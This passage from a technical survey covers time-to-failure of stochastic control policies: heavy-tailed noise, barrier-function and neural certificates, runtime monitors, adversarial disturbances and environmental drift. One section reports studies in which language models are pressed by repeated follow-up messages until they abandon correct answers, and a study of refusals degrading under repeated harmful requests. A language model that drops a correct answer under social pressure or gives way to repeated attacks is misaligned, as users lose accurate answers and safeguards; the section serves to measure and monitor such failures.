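Suppose one jump arrives per unit of time on average, and its size exceeds $y$ with probability $(\sigma/y)^\alpha$ for any $y$ above $\sigma$. Here $\sigma$ sets the scale of the jumps, since noise of this kind may have no finite standard deviation. If the noise is weak, the system is nearly always close to rest, and it fails when a single jump exceeds the distance $a$ to the edge. The expected time is then about

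$$E[T] \approx \left(\frac{a}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 1.5$, halving the noise multiplies the expected time by only 2.8. Raising the expected time from 1,000 to 1 million requires noise 100 times weaker. In the linear example with Gaussian noise, reducing the noise by about 28% is enough.

In *First exit times of solutions of non-linear stochastic differential equations*, Imkeller and Pavlyukevich (2004) studied a system under both Gaussian noise and heavy-tailed jumps, and found that the jumps make the results very different from the purely Gaussian case. *The first exit problem of reaction-diffusion equations for small multiplicative Lévy noise* (2017) extends the analysis to systems spread out in space and finds the same mechanism. The system settles back near rest well before the next large jump, so the frequency of large jumps sets the rate of failure. *First exit times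 for Lévy-driven diffusions with exponentially light jumps* (2007) covers the case between Gaussian and heavy-tailed noise, where the probability of a jump falls exponentially with its size.

The feedback strength $k$ does not appear in the heavy-tailed formula because the controller has no time to act during a jump. Stronger feedback raises $V$ and can greatly extend the expected time under Gaussian noise, but it hardly helps against a jump that carries the system past the edge. Two policies can therefore rank differently under Gaussian and heavy-tailed noise, even if the typical disturbance is the same size.

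Very long expected times depend heavily on the model's assumptions about rare disturbances. If one step in 100,000 meets a kerb that no controller could handle, the expected time cannot exceed 100,000 steps, however large $V$ is. A time of $10^{15}$ steps calculated for Gaussian terrain therefore applies to real ground only if that ground has almost no such obstacles.

Rapid escape can be useful during training. In *On the Sample Complexity and Metastability of Heavy-tailed Policy Search*, Bedi, Parayil and colleagues (2021) trained policies that drew their actions from heavy-tailed distributions. They showed that the time the policy's parameters take to leave a poor local optimum grows only polynomially with the optimum's width, whereas it grows exponentially for lighter-tailed policies. A policy that kept drawing actions this way after training would itself introduce large disturbances.

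### Measuring a curve or estimating $V$

Saglam and Byl optimised their controllers at a single noise strength, which they explained must be chosen carefully. If the noise is too weak, the expected times are too large for the software to calculate, and if it is too strong, all the controllers fail quickly and are hard to tell apart. They chose a suitable strength by calculating the expected time at several strengths from the same mesh, which takes little more computation than calculating it at one.

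Without a mesh, a tester can run the policy at a few noise strengths that make it fail often, and plot the logarithm of the average time against $1/\sigma^2$. If the small-noise law applies, the points should lie close to a straight line whose slope estimates $V$. In the linear example, the expected times are 1.4 at $\sigma = 1$ and 27 at $\sigma = 0.5$, which give a slope of 0.98, close to the true value of 1. Extending the line to $\sigma = 0.25$ predicts an expected time of 3.6 million. The actual value is 2.0 million, so the estimate is useful given how short the two measured times were.

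The extrapolation can be badly wrong if the policy has more than one way to fail. Suppose a policy can fail in two independent ways, whose expected times are the $T_1$ and $T_2$ of the earlier example. At $\sigma = 1$, nearly all failures are of the second kind, and the policy lasts about 19 steps. At $\sigma = 0.8$, it lasts about 88. A straight line through these two points gives 74,000 steps at $\sigma = 0.5$, but the true value is about 5,300, because most failures are now of the first kind. Recording how each run fails can help reveal this problem in advance, since a kind of failure that becomes more common as the noise weakens may become the main one at still weaker noise.

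$V$ can also be calculated directly if the system's equations are known. Li, Yuan and Xu (2022), in *Controlling mean exit time of stochastic dynamical systems*, trained a neural network to calculate the quasi-potential of a two-dimensional model with two stable states. They say the older method of calculating it point by point on a mesh is extremely slow. They then adjusted the mean exit time to a chosen value by adding a control proportional to the gradient of the quasi-potential, which raises or lowers $V$ without changing the most likely escape path.

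For a robot with many joints, searching for the path to failure with the lowest action may be more practical than mapping the whole quasi-potential. The action of any path found is an upper limit on $V$, but the search may miss a path with lower action, so the policy may be less robust than the result suggests.

A single noise strength is thus a weak basis for comparing policies. If the noise in use is known and failures are frequent enough to measure, a curve of expected time across that range of noise strengths is a better guide than $V$, because it includes the factor that $V$ leaves out. An estimate of $V$ is most useful when the noise in use is so weak that failures take too long to observe.

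## Proving a lower bound on the time to failure

A tester would need about three billion steps without a failure to show that a policy lasts at least a billion steps on average. If the equations of the policy and the system are known, a proof can sometimes replace the test. The proof covers every state and disturbance in the model, so it accounts for failures too rare to appear in simulation, but it holds only for that model.

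### Barrier functions

Most such proofs use a stochastic barrier function, which gives each state $s$ a score $B(s)$ for how close it is to failure. The score must meet three conditions:

- $B(s) \ge 0$ for every state;
- $B(s) \ge 1$ for every failed state;
- from every safe state, the expected score one step later is at most $B(s) + c$, where $c$ is a small constant.

The score may jump on any single step, because the third condition limits only its average rise.

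Take a run that starts at $s_0$, and freeze its score at the moment it fails. After $n$ steps the expected score is at most $B(s_0) + cn$. Failed runs have a score of at least 1 and no run has a negative score, so the probability of failure cannot exceed the expected score:

$$P(T \le n) \le B(s_0) + cn.$$

*Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves this bound for systems whose policy is a neural network.

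The survival function is therefore at least $1 - B(s_0) - cn$, a straight line that reaches zero after $(1-B(s_0))/c$ steps. The expected time to failure is the sum of the survival function, so it is at least the area of the triangle under this line:

$$E[T] \ge \frac{(1-B(s_0))^2}{2c}.$$

With $B(s_0) = 0.01$ and $c = 0.000001$, the policy lasts at least 490,000 steps on average. It also has at least a 98.9% chance of surviving the first 1,000 steps.

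If $c$ is zero, the probability of ever failing is at most $B(s_0)$. A metastable system is certain to fail eventually, so $c$ must be positive whenever $B(s_0)$ is below 1.

### How loose the bound is

The triangle gives away at least half of the expected time that the same function can prove. The frozen score rises by at most $c$ on average in each step before failure and not at all afterwards, so its total expected rise is at most $c\,E[T]$. If failure is certain, the expected score has to climb from $B(s_0)$ to at least 1. Therefore

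$$E[T] \ge \frac{1-B(s_0)}{c}.$$

If failure is not certain, the expected time is infinite, so the bound still holds. In the example, the bound is 990,000 steps instead of 490,000.

This second bound can be exact. Let $m(s)$ be the true expected time to failure from state $s$, and let $M$ be its largest value. Then $B(s) = 1 - m(s)/M$ is a barrier function with $c = 1/M$. In the earlier three-state example, $B$ is 0 at the centre and 0.099 at the edge, with $c = 1/1{,}010$. From the centre, the second bound gives the true value of 1,010 steps, while the triangle gives 505. Finding a good barrier function therefore amounts to approximating the expected time from every state, and errors in that approximation can loosen the bound much further.

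A straight line is also a poor description of how a metastable system fails. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (2019) lets the permitted rise depend on the state, which gives bounds that are never worse than those from a constant $c$ and often better when the noise is strong. For example, if the expected rise from each safe state is at most $c\,(1-B(s))$, then

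$$S(n) \ge (1-B(s_0))(1-c)^n.$$

This bound decays geometrically, as the true survival curve of a metastable system does. With the numbers above, it guarantees at least a 37% chance of surviving 990,000 steps, while the linear bound gives no guarantee for that many steps.

In practice, how loose the bound is depends on the system, the noise and the training. Zhi and colleagues trained their barrier functions with an added penalty on any gap between the proven survival probability and the simulated one. This raised their lower bounds on the probability of never failing by 47.5% on average, so functions trained without the penalty were valid but far from the best available. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) also obtains tighter lower bounds, by letting the function change over time, but this takes more computation.

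Another approach is to bound the exit time directly. *Moment-SOS hierarchy and exit time of stochastic processes* (Henrion, Junca and Velasco, 2021) computes sequences of upper and lower bounds on exit-time quantities by solving larger and larger optimisation problems. The method requires the system's equations to be polynomials, which rules out most neural-network policies.

### Ranking supermartingales

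A ranking supermartingale is easy to confuse with a barrier function, but it usually serves the opposite purpose. It is a non-negative function $V$ that falls by at least $\varepsilon$ per step on average until the system reaches a target set. Since $V$ cannot go below zero, the expected time to reach the target is at most

$$\frac{V(s_0)}{\varepsilon}.$$

If the target is a desirable set, such as a robot's upright positions after a push, this guarantees fast recovery. It does not give a lower bound on the time to failure.

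In *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) use such functions to prove that a system reaches a target set and stays there. They assume that the system can never leave the set once inside. This assumption can hold in their experiments because the noise is bounded, but it fails for a robot walking on Gaussian terrain.

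If the target is the set of failed states, the same formula gives an upper bound on the expected time to failure. A barrier function and a ranking supermartingale for failure can thus bound the true value from below and above, respectively. The true expected time falls by exactly one per step on average, so it is itself a ranking supermartingale with $\varepsilon = 1$.

### Training and checking a neural certificate

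Researchers usually can't write down a suitable function by hand for a neural-network policy, so they train a second neural network to serve as $B$ or $V$ and then check that it meets the conditions everywhere. This second network is called a neural certificate.

1. Choose a grid of states and simulate several possible next states from each.
2. Train a candidate network, penalising it wherever the sampled states violate one of the conditions.
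3. Check the candidate rigorously over the whole state space.
4. If the check fails at some state, add that state to the training data, with new samples of what follows it, and retrain.
5. Stop when a candidate passes or time runs out.

Running out of time proves nothing about the policy, because a valid certificate may exist that the training did not find.

The check in step 3 requires a guaranteed upper limit on the expected score, and sampling gives only a statistical estimate. To get this limit for one state, Lechner and colleagues divide the possible disturbances into small cells and use the highest score that any disturbance in each cell could produce.

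To cover the states between grid points, they use Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function's output can change when its input changes. Let $L_f$, $L_\pi$ and $L_B$ be these constants for the system, the policy and the certificate, and suppose every state lies within a distance $\tau$ of a grid point. Moving from the grid point to that state changes the action by at most $L_\pi\tau$ and the next state by at most $L_f(1+L_\pi)\tau$. The expected rise in score then changes by at most

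$$\tau K = \tau L_B\,[\,L_f(1+L_\pi) + 1\,].$$

If the expected rise at every grid point is at most $c - \tau K$, it is at most $c$ everywhere.

This margin makes long failure times hard to prove. At the state with the lowest score, the expected score cannot fall, so $c$ must be at least $\tau L_B L_f(1+L_\pi)$. The score must also rise from $B(s_0)$ to 1 over the distance $d$ between the start and the nearest failed state, so $L_B$ is at least $(1-B(s_0))/d$. If $L_f(1+L_\pi)$ is at least 1, as is typical when each step changes the state only slightly, the bound on the expected time cannot exceed $d/\tau$ steps. With $\tau = 0.01$ and failure half a unit away, the bound is at most 50 steps. Proving 990,000 steps this way would take a grid with nearly a million points between the start and failure, or roughly $10^{12}$ points in two dimensions.

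Checks that adapt to each part of the state space can avoid this limit. Mathiesen and Calvert (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, use bound propagation, which passes a whole cell of states through the network to bound its output. Their branch-and-bound scheme makes the check more scalable. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, use a similar method, splitting only the cells where the check fails.

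Reinforcement learning may also help to find candidates. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) proved that, with a suitable reward, subtracting a policy's value function from a constant gives a valid certificate. The barrier function $1 - m(s)/M$ is similar, because $m$ is the value function for a reward of one per step survived. But their certificates prove that a policy meets its specification with probability one, which is impossible for a metastable system if the specification is never to fail. They tested the idea on a small grid world where they could calculate the value function exactly. A candidate built from an approximate value function would still need to be checked.

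### The systems certified so far

The main experiments with neural policies cover small systems, and none of them reports a lower bound on the expected time to failure.

| Work | Systems | State variables | What the certificate bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lechner and colleagues | Inverted pendulum and one other system | 2 | Time to reach a target set | 3 and 9 minutes |
| Zhi and colleagues | Pendulum, CartPole and two standard test systems | 2 to 4 | Probability of survival | 5 to 39 minutes for a lower bound over unlimited time |
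| Neustroev and colleagues | Inverted pendulum | 2 | Probability of reaching a target safely and of staying there | 15 seconds per check, about three checks |

Zhi and colleagues added uniform noise to the observations. With the smallest noise they tried on CartPole, they saw no failures in simulation but could not find an ordinary certificate that the system never fails. They did find a relaxed certificate, which looks two steps ahead at a time. Relaxed certificates for the probability of survival were about 25% faster to train but gave looser bounds.

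Neustroev and colleagues were the first to formally verify neural certificates for continuous-time systems under random noise. A proof for a discretised model does not automatically hold for the continuous system, because the model only approximates it.

The computation needed for a uniform grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as Lechner and colleagues acknowledge. The meshes of Saglam and of Talele and Byl avoided this by including only states the robot reaches. A proof cannot simply do the same, because it must cover every state the noise could lead to, however unlikely.

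### What the guarantee rests on

A certificate is valid only if the model has the right dynamics and the right noise distribution, and small errors matter when the guaranteed time is long. Suppose that at each step the real system may do something outside the model with probability $q$. Any score above 1 can be lowered to 1 without breaking the conditions, so such an event raises the score by at most 1. The expected rise per step is then at most $c + q$, and the guarantee becomes

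$$E[T] \ge \frac{1-B(s_0)}{c+q}.$$

In the earlier example, an unmodelled kerb on one step in 100,000 lowers the guaranteed time from 990,000 steps to 90,000. To rule out kerbs that frequent with 95% confidence, an engineer would have to inspect about 300,000 steps of ground and find none. The engineer still needs a long test despite the proof, but surveying the ground may be easier and safer than running the robot over it.

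The dynamics may also be uncertain. *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2022) certifies systems modeled by a neural network. Such a proof applies only to the network's predictions, so any difference between them and the real system must be bounded separately.

Mallik and Žikelić (2026), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, allow for unknown constants in the model, such as a failure rate known only to lie in some range. They treat each constant as an extra state variable that never changes, so one certificate can cover the whole range. The proof still applies to the real system only if that system is one of the models covered. They tested the method only on random walks.

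Another approach is to check the certificate while the system runs. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that bets on the certificate being wrong. It starts with one unit of money, gains when the score rises by more than the certificate allows, and raises an alarm if it reaches 20 units. As long as the certificate is valid, no betting strategy can make money on average, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the system runs.

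In one test, weakening a controller's output by 5% violated the certificate's condition at every step, but each of the three monitors raised an alarm in at most 19 of 50 runs. When the output was weakened by 20%, all three raised an alarm in every run, with median delays of about 1,300 to 2,300 observations.

Small violations are hard to detect because the score fluctuates from step to step. In the paper's guarantee, the number of observations needed scales with the inverse square of the violation's size, so a violation one-tenth as large takes about 100 times as many observations to detect. This is a particular problem for long-lived policies. If the score in the earlier example actually rose by 0.001 per step instead of 0.000001, the guaranteed time would fall from 990,000 steps to 990, and the policy might fail long before the monitor raised an alarm.

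## When the disturbance is chosen by an adversary

An attacker who tampers with a sensor, or a user who tries to talk a language model out of a correct answer, can look for the disturbances that do the most harm to a particular policy, whereas random noise is drawn without regard to the policy. The measure of robustness is then the shortest expected time to failure that any permitted disturbance can cause.

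### The worst-case recursion

For each safe state $i$, let $\mathcal{Q}_i$ be the set of transition probabilities from which the adversary can choose. The worst-case expected time replaces the average in the ordinary recursion with the lowest average that the adversary can arrange:

$$\underline{m}_i = 1 + \min_{q \in \mathcal{Q}_i} \sum_j q_j\, \underline{m}_j .$$

The sum runs over safe states, as before. Krak, T'Joens and De Bock (2019) prove in *Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* that the smallest non-negative solution is the exact worst case for a finite chain. They assume that each set is closed and convex, and that a choice in one state does not restrict the choices in another. Under these conditions, an adversary that remembers the whole run or changes tactics over time can do no better than one that always makes the same choice in the same state.

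Take the earlier system with a centre, an edge and a failed state, and let the adversary move 0.05 of probability towards danger at every step. The chance of going from centre to edge rises from 0.01 to 0.06, and the chance of failing at the edge rises from 0.10 to 0.15. The equations become

$$\underline{m}_{\text{centre}} = 1 + 0.94\,\underline{m}_{\text{centre}} + 0.06\,\underline{m}_{\text{edge}}, \qquad \underline{m}_{\text{edge}} = 1 + 0.85\,\underline{m}_{\text{centre}}.$$

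Starting from the centre, the expected time to failure falls from 1,010 steps to about 118. Most of this reduction comes from the adversary's actions at the centre, where it makes visits to the edge six times as frequent. The expected time would be 177 steps if the adversary could act only at the centre, and 673 if it could act only at the edge.

The expected time to failure depends on which states the adversary can shift probability to. If it could shift 0.05 from the centre directly to failure, the expected time would be under 20 steps.

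A policy can have an infinite worst-case expected time to failure and still be likely to fail. *Relation between Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (Sangalli, Quaeghebeur and Krak, 2026) gives an example. Suppose the adversary picks a whole number $n$, and at each step the run fails with probability $1/n$ or reaches a permanently safe state with probability $1/n^2$. With $n = 99$, the run eventually fails with probability 99%. But for every $n$ there is some chance that the run never fails, so the expected time is always infinite. The danger would show up in the worst-case probability of surviving a given number of steps.

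The barrier functions of the previous section also apply when an adversary chooses the disturbance. If the expected score rises by at most $c$ per step under every permitted disturbance, then $(1-B(s_0))/c$ is also a lower bound on the worst-case expected time to failure. The average time to failure measured under any known attack gives an upper bound on the same quantity, apart from sampling error.

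### Specifying the adversary

A worst-case time is meaningless without a limit on the adversary, since an unlimited one could make almost any policy fail at once. Research on learned controllers mostly limits how far the adversary can shift the policy's observations at each step. In the usual definition, which Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) use in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, each number in the observation may differ from its true value by at most $\epsilon$. The recursion is then

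$$\underline{m}(s) = 1 + \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} E\big[\,\underline{m}\big(f(s, \pi(s+\delta), w)\big)\big],$$

where $\delta$ is the shift, the average is over the remaining random noise $w$, and $\underline{m}$ is zero for failed states. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for such tests, uses limits of 0.075 for the simulated Hopper, 0.05 for the two-legged Walker2d and 0.15 for HalfCheetah, all on normalised observations.

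Other adversaries interfere with actions. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes one that has a fixed probability of replacing the policy's action at each step and another that blends its own action with the policy's.

An adversary's best tactics change when the total number of interventions in a run is limited. In the three-state example, a single intervention shortens the expected time to failure by 5 steps if the adversary acts at the centre, and by about 50 if it waits for the run to reach the edge. With ten interventions, its best plan is to save them all for the edge, which reduces the expected time to about 740 steps. An adversary that can act at every step does more damage at the centre only because runs spend much more time there. To calculate the worst case when interventions are limited, the state must include the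 number left.

Waiting for the edge also requires the adversary to observe the state. If it had to choose in advance when to make its single intervention, it would usually act at the centre and shorten the run by only about 5 steps.

The adversary's knowledge of the policy matters too. Researchers usually can't solve the recursion exactly for a neural-network policy, so they train a second policy as the attacker and reward it when the first policy does badly. If the first policy's reward is one point per step survived, the attacker learns to shorten the time to failure. The attacker's success depends on how well its training goes, so *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests each training method against 2,328 trained attackers per environment, compared with 30, 50 or 216 in earlier work it cites.

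Using more attackers makes a tester less likely to miss a weakness. But the lowest of 2,328 noisy averages is low partly by chance, so the tester should run the strongest attacker again before reporting its result.

### Why random noise might predict the effect of an attack

When Gaussian noise is weak, the expected time to failure depends mainly on $V$, the least effort that pushes the system out of its safe region. An adversary acting through the same channels as the noise can force a failure only if its total effort is at least $V$. The policy that lasts longest under sufficiently weak noise is therefore also the one that takes the most effort to make fail.

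Control theorists have found a similar connection for a criterion that penalises early failures more heavily than the ordinary mean does. *An escape time criterion for queueing networks* shows that, as the queues' capacity grows, the optimal value of this criterion approaches the value of a deterministic game. In this game, an opponent tries to make the queues overflow and incurs a larger penalty for driving them in less likely ways. *On the risk-sensitive escape control for diffusion processes* (2014) describes a similar link for systems as the noise shrinks to zero.

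The argument doesn't carry over to an adversary whose push is limited at each step. In the earlier linear example, with feedback strength $k$ and failure at a distance $a$, the total effort needed to cause failure is $ka^2$, but the steady push needed is $ka$. At a noise strength of 1, a stiff controller in a tight space, with $k=4$ and $a=1$, lasts about 7 time units on average, while a loose one with more room, with $k=1$ and $a=2.5$, lasts about 200. Yet a steady push of 3 makes the loose system fail in less than 2 time units, while the stiff one settles at a distance of 0.75 and never fails.

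### A failure that random noise almost never finds

The argument can fail at any noise strength a tester could use, even for an adversary with limited effort. Suppose a robot sees through a camera with 10,000 pixels, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01. Its policy has one weakness, a particular pattern of slightly lighter and darker pixels. The robot falls at once if the noise has a component of more than 0.1 along this pattern.

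Random noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01 in any one direction, so the robot falls only when the noise reaches ten standard deviations, and the expected time to failure is more than $10^{23}$ steps. But an adversary who knows the pattern can make the robot fall immediately by shifting each pixel by just over 0.001, about a tenth the size of the ordinary noise.

A second policy has no such weakness, but fails whenever the total size of the noise (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel errors) exceeds 1.03. Ordinary noise has a total size of about 1, so this policy lasts only about 85,000 steps on average. But an adversary must shift the pixels about ten times as far to make it fail as to make the first policy fail. The first policy would do far better in a test with random noise, although it is much easier to attack.

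The small-noise law still applies here. If the noise were 10% weaker, the second policy would have the longer expected time, as its larger $V$ implies. But both times would then exceed $10^{28}$ steps, so no ordinary test could detect the change in ranking.

### Learned policies under random noise and under attack

Rankings also change in experiments with simulated robots. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) lists average scores for the same policies under random and adversarial shifts in their observations. The results below are for the Hopper, with shifts limited to 0.075 per step. The last three training methods are variants of PPO designed to resist attacks.

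| Training | No disturbance | Random noise | Strongest attack tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,081 | 2,923 | 79 |
| SA-PPO | 3,518 | 2,835 | 1,286 |
| RADIAL-PPO | 3,254 | 3,170 | 993 |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,629 | 3,546 | 1,171 |

The ordinary PPO policy loses 5% of its score to random noise and 97% to the strongest attack. SA-PPO has the lowest score of the four policies under random noise but the highest under attack. A tester who compared these two policies under random noise alone would pick ordinary PPO, which is far easier to attack.

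These scores also reward speed, but they include a point for every step survived, so a score of 79 in an episode of up to 1,000 steps probably means the robot fell early.

The strongest attack differs from policy to policy. One attack reduced PPO's score to 79 and SA-PPO's to 1,476, while another reduced them to 823 and 1,286 respectively. A test with only the second attack would have made PPO's score under the strongest attack seem about ten times higher than it was. For Walker2d, SA-PPO scored 4,875 undisturbed, 4,907 with random noise and 997 under the strongest attack. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the same scores with their spreads. The spread for the attacked score is 1,152, so the outcome of an attack varied greatly.

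Attacks that aim only to disrupt the next action can miss the worst case, because the effects of the most harmful error may build up over many steps. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested three such attacks at per-step limits from 0 to 0.05. On a simulated lunar lander, a crude one-step attack reduced one policy's average score to 79% of its undisturbed level, while a ten-step search for a better disturbance reduced it only to 85%.

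Mohan and colleagues' results also show how a bad policy can look robust. A poorly trained lander scored higher under attack than without it, which they warn against reading as robustness. One of their driving policies kept exactly 100% of its score under every attack and every defence, including defences that badly distorted the observations of another driving policy. This may be because its actions hardly depended on what it observed.

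Resistance to attacks does not guarantee resistance to random noise either. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) added random errors of size 0.05 to the observations of two driving policies trained with adversaries. One policy's actions never changed by more than 0.15, but the other's occasionally changed by more than 0.2. The paper concludes that the second policy's robustness did not carry over well to random noise. This is weak evidence about failure, since the paper notes that such changes may not have severe consequences.

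*Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* provides evidence in the other direction. Training with an adversary made a biped much better at coping with random changes to its velocity commands. At the second-highest noise level, it succeeded in 85 of 100 runs, compared with 34 for the policy trained without an adversary. At the highest level, the figures were 73 and 12. If success means not falling and the hazard rate is constant, adversarial training made the expected time to failure between six and seven times as long at both levels. However, the adversary had also disturbed the velocity commands during training, so the test resembled the training.

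Surviving random noise is poor evidence that a policy will survive an attack, unless the tester knows that the policy has no narrow weakness and that the adversary is limited to disturbances similar to the noise. Training against an adversary can improve robustness to both noise and attacks, but the two need to be tested separately.

### Language models under persistent questioning

The same statistics apply to a conversation in which someone keeps challenging a language model's answer. *Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) analyses 36,951 conversational turns from nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, on a benchmark of 700 questions from 39 subjects. After a correct first answer, the model receives up to eight follow-up messages that express doubt, appeal to expertise or suggest a wrong answer. Failure is the first incorrect answer, and a conversation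 that stays correct through all eight rounds is censored.

This adversary has a total budget of eight messages. Its messages follow fixed templates, so an adversary that adapted to the model's replies might cause failure sooner.

A Kaplan-Meier curve would show how many conversations survive each round, but Li and colleagues also wanted to know what makes failure more likely. They fitted three kinds of survival model:

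- Cox models multiply a baseline hazard by a factor that depends on features of the conversation, $h(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta \cdot x}$.
- Accelerated failure time models stretch or shrink the time to failure itself, $\log T = \theta \cdot x + \text{noise}$.
- Random survival forests average the predictions of many decision trees.

All three kinds of model ranked conversations well by how soon they would fail. The best accelerated failure time models put 87.4% of comparable pairs in the right order, against 86.8% for the better Cox model and 84.5% for the forest. The accelerated models also had about half the Cox models' error in predicted survival probabilities. That advantage is doubtful because one of the accelerated models has an error of exactly 0.000 in the eighth round, which is implausible and suggests a problem with how the scoring treats the end of the test.

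The features of most interest measure drift in meaning. A separate model converts each message to a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Abrupt drift is the distance between consecutive messages, and cumulative drift is the sum of these distances so far. Abrupt drift greatly increased the risk of failure. For GPT-4o, the Cox model gives a hazard about 4.7 times as high, and the accelerated failure time model gives a time to failure about 0.15 times as long. Cumulative drift had the opposite effect, with the time to failure 1.4 to 2.6 times as long across the models. Li and colleagues interpret this as adaptation by models that have survived several changes.

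Another explanation is that cumulative drift can only grow while the conversation continues. If every new message added a distance of 0.5, a conversation that failed in round two would have a total of 0.5, and one that lasted eight rounds would have 3.5, even if drift had no effect on risk. This could inflate the result of the accelerated models because they use one summary per conversation. The Cox models avoid the simplest form of this problem by comparing conversations at the same round. But conversations that have survived large changes may involve easier questions or firmer answers, which would make them less likely to fail later whether or not drift has any effect.

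The paper also describes the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift as high-risk. Their median survival was 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 for low-risk conversations, which is hard to reconcile with cumulative drift being protective. The result for abrupt drift is limited by the use of only eight message templates. A large distance may mark the arrival of a particularly persuasive template, so the change in meaning may not be the cause.

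The features may help predict failure even if the causes are uncertain. In a test on 140 conversations, a monitor based on an accelerated model raised an alarm before the first wrong answer in 76% of the 88 conversations that failed, typically two rounds ahead. It gave false alarms in 19% of the 52 that did not fail. A simple threshold on drift caught 62% of the failures and gave false alarms in 32% of the other conversations.

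Researchers have begun to analyse failures to refuse harmful requests in the same way. In a preliminary study of three models, *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) found that one model deteriorated rapidly under repeated attempts while the other two were moderately vulnerable throughout.

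## When the environment changes

Using a single expected time to failure means assuming that the transition probabilities stay the same for as long as the system is expected to last. Both the Markov chain calculation and the estimate from total running time depend on this assumption, called stationarity.

The assumption that the robot and its environment stay the same is hardest to defend for the most robust policies, because their expected times extend furthest beyond any test. Saglam's switching policy has a calculated expected time of 1.8 billion steps. At two steps per second, that is 28 years of continuous walking. The motors would wear out long before then, but the calculation doesn't account for wear. At the same pace, $10^{15}$ steps would take about 16 million years.

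### Slow drift

Suppose a new robot has a hazard rate of 0.001 per step, and wear doubles this rate every 200 steps. If the hazard stayed constant, the expected time would be 1,000 steps. With the drift, the survival function is approximately

$$S(t) \approx \exp\!\left[-0.2885\,\big(2^{t/200} - 1\big)\right],$$

where 0.2885 is $0.001 \times 200/\ln 2$. Adding up this curve gives an expected time of about 360 steps. Only about 0.01% of runs reach 1,000 steps, compared with 37% under a constant hazard.

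A short test would probably miss the drift. If a tester ran 1,000 new robots for 100 steps each, about 113 would fail, and dividing the total running time by the number of failures would give an estimated time to failure of 840 steps. About 53 of the failures would come in the first 50 steps and 60 in the next 50, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Drift also limits the benefit of starting with a more robust policy. The table shows the expected time to failure for several initial hazard rates, all doubling every 200 steps.

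| Initial hazard rate | Expected time if it stays constant | Expected time if it doubles every 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 360 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 890 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,530 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,190 |

Making the robot ten times safer when new adds at most about 660 steps to its expected time to failure, because the drift undoes the improvement in that time. A robot with a constant hazard of 1 in 1,000 would last longer, on average, than one that starts at 1 in 10,000 and wears in this way, but a test on new robots would rank the second robot as safer.

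An environment can also wander in no particular direction. Novoa-Hernández (2026), in *Expected Survival-Time Bounds for Robust Optimization Over Time under Isotropic Gaussian Dynamics*, studies a solution that nobody updates after deployment, such as the settings of a controller. At each change, the best value of each of $d$ settings moves by a Gaussian step of standard deviation $\sigma$. The solution fails when its distance from the best settings exceeds $\delta$. The squared distance grows by $d\sigma^2$ per change on average, so a solution that starts at a distance $\epsilon_0$ has an expected time to failure of at least

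$$\frac{\delta^2 - \epsilon_0^2}{d\sigma^2}$$

changes. With $\delta = 1$, $\epsilon_0 = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the bound for two settings is 37.5 changes, and simulated runs averaged 43.6. With ten settings they averaged 9.0, and with a hundred only 1.07.

When the drift is slow, halving $\sigma$ roughly quadruples the expected time to failure. In a system with feedback, halving weak noise can multiply that time by tens of thousands because the feedback keeps pulling the state back, but nothing in this model pulls the environment back. Better optimisation is also of limited use, since starting from the exact best settings raises the two-setting bound only from 37.5 to 50 changes.

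An engineer has to estimate $\sigma$ to use the bound. Novoa-Hernández tested how errors in this estimate affect the verdict on whether a solution will last ten changes. In a borderline case with ten settings, typical errors of 5% to 20% left the verdict unchanged in only 33% to 63% of runs. With two settings, where the solution lasts much longer than required, the verdict never changed. The formula does not cover drift in a steady direction, which would use up the permitted distance at a constant speed.

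### Conditions that come and go

Suppose a robot has a hazard rate of 0.0001 on dry ground and 0.1 on ice, and that half of its running time would be on each if it never fell. The expected time depends on how long each condition lasts. Let $h_i$ be the hazard rate in condition $i$ and $R_{ij}$ the probability that condition $j$ follows it at the next step. Then

$$m_i = 1 + (1-h_i)\sum_j R_{ij}\, m_j .$$

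The table gives the solution for a robot that is equally likely to start on either surface.

| Average length of each condition | Expected time to failure (steps) |
|---|---|
| The whole run | 5,005 |
| 10,000 steps | 2,511 |
| 1,000 steps | 472 |
| 100 steps | 68 |
| Redrawn at every step | 20 |

A robot usually falls within a few dozen steps of reaching ice, so its expected time to failure is mostly the time before it gets there. If each run keeps one condition throughout, half the runs last 10,000 steps on average and the other half last 10, so the mean of 5,005 describes neither group. If the condition is instead redrawn at every step, all runs have the average hazard rate of about 0.05 per step, and the mean of 20 steps is accurate.

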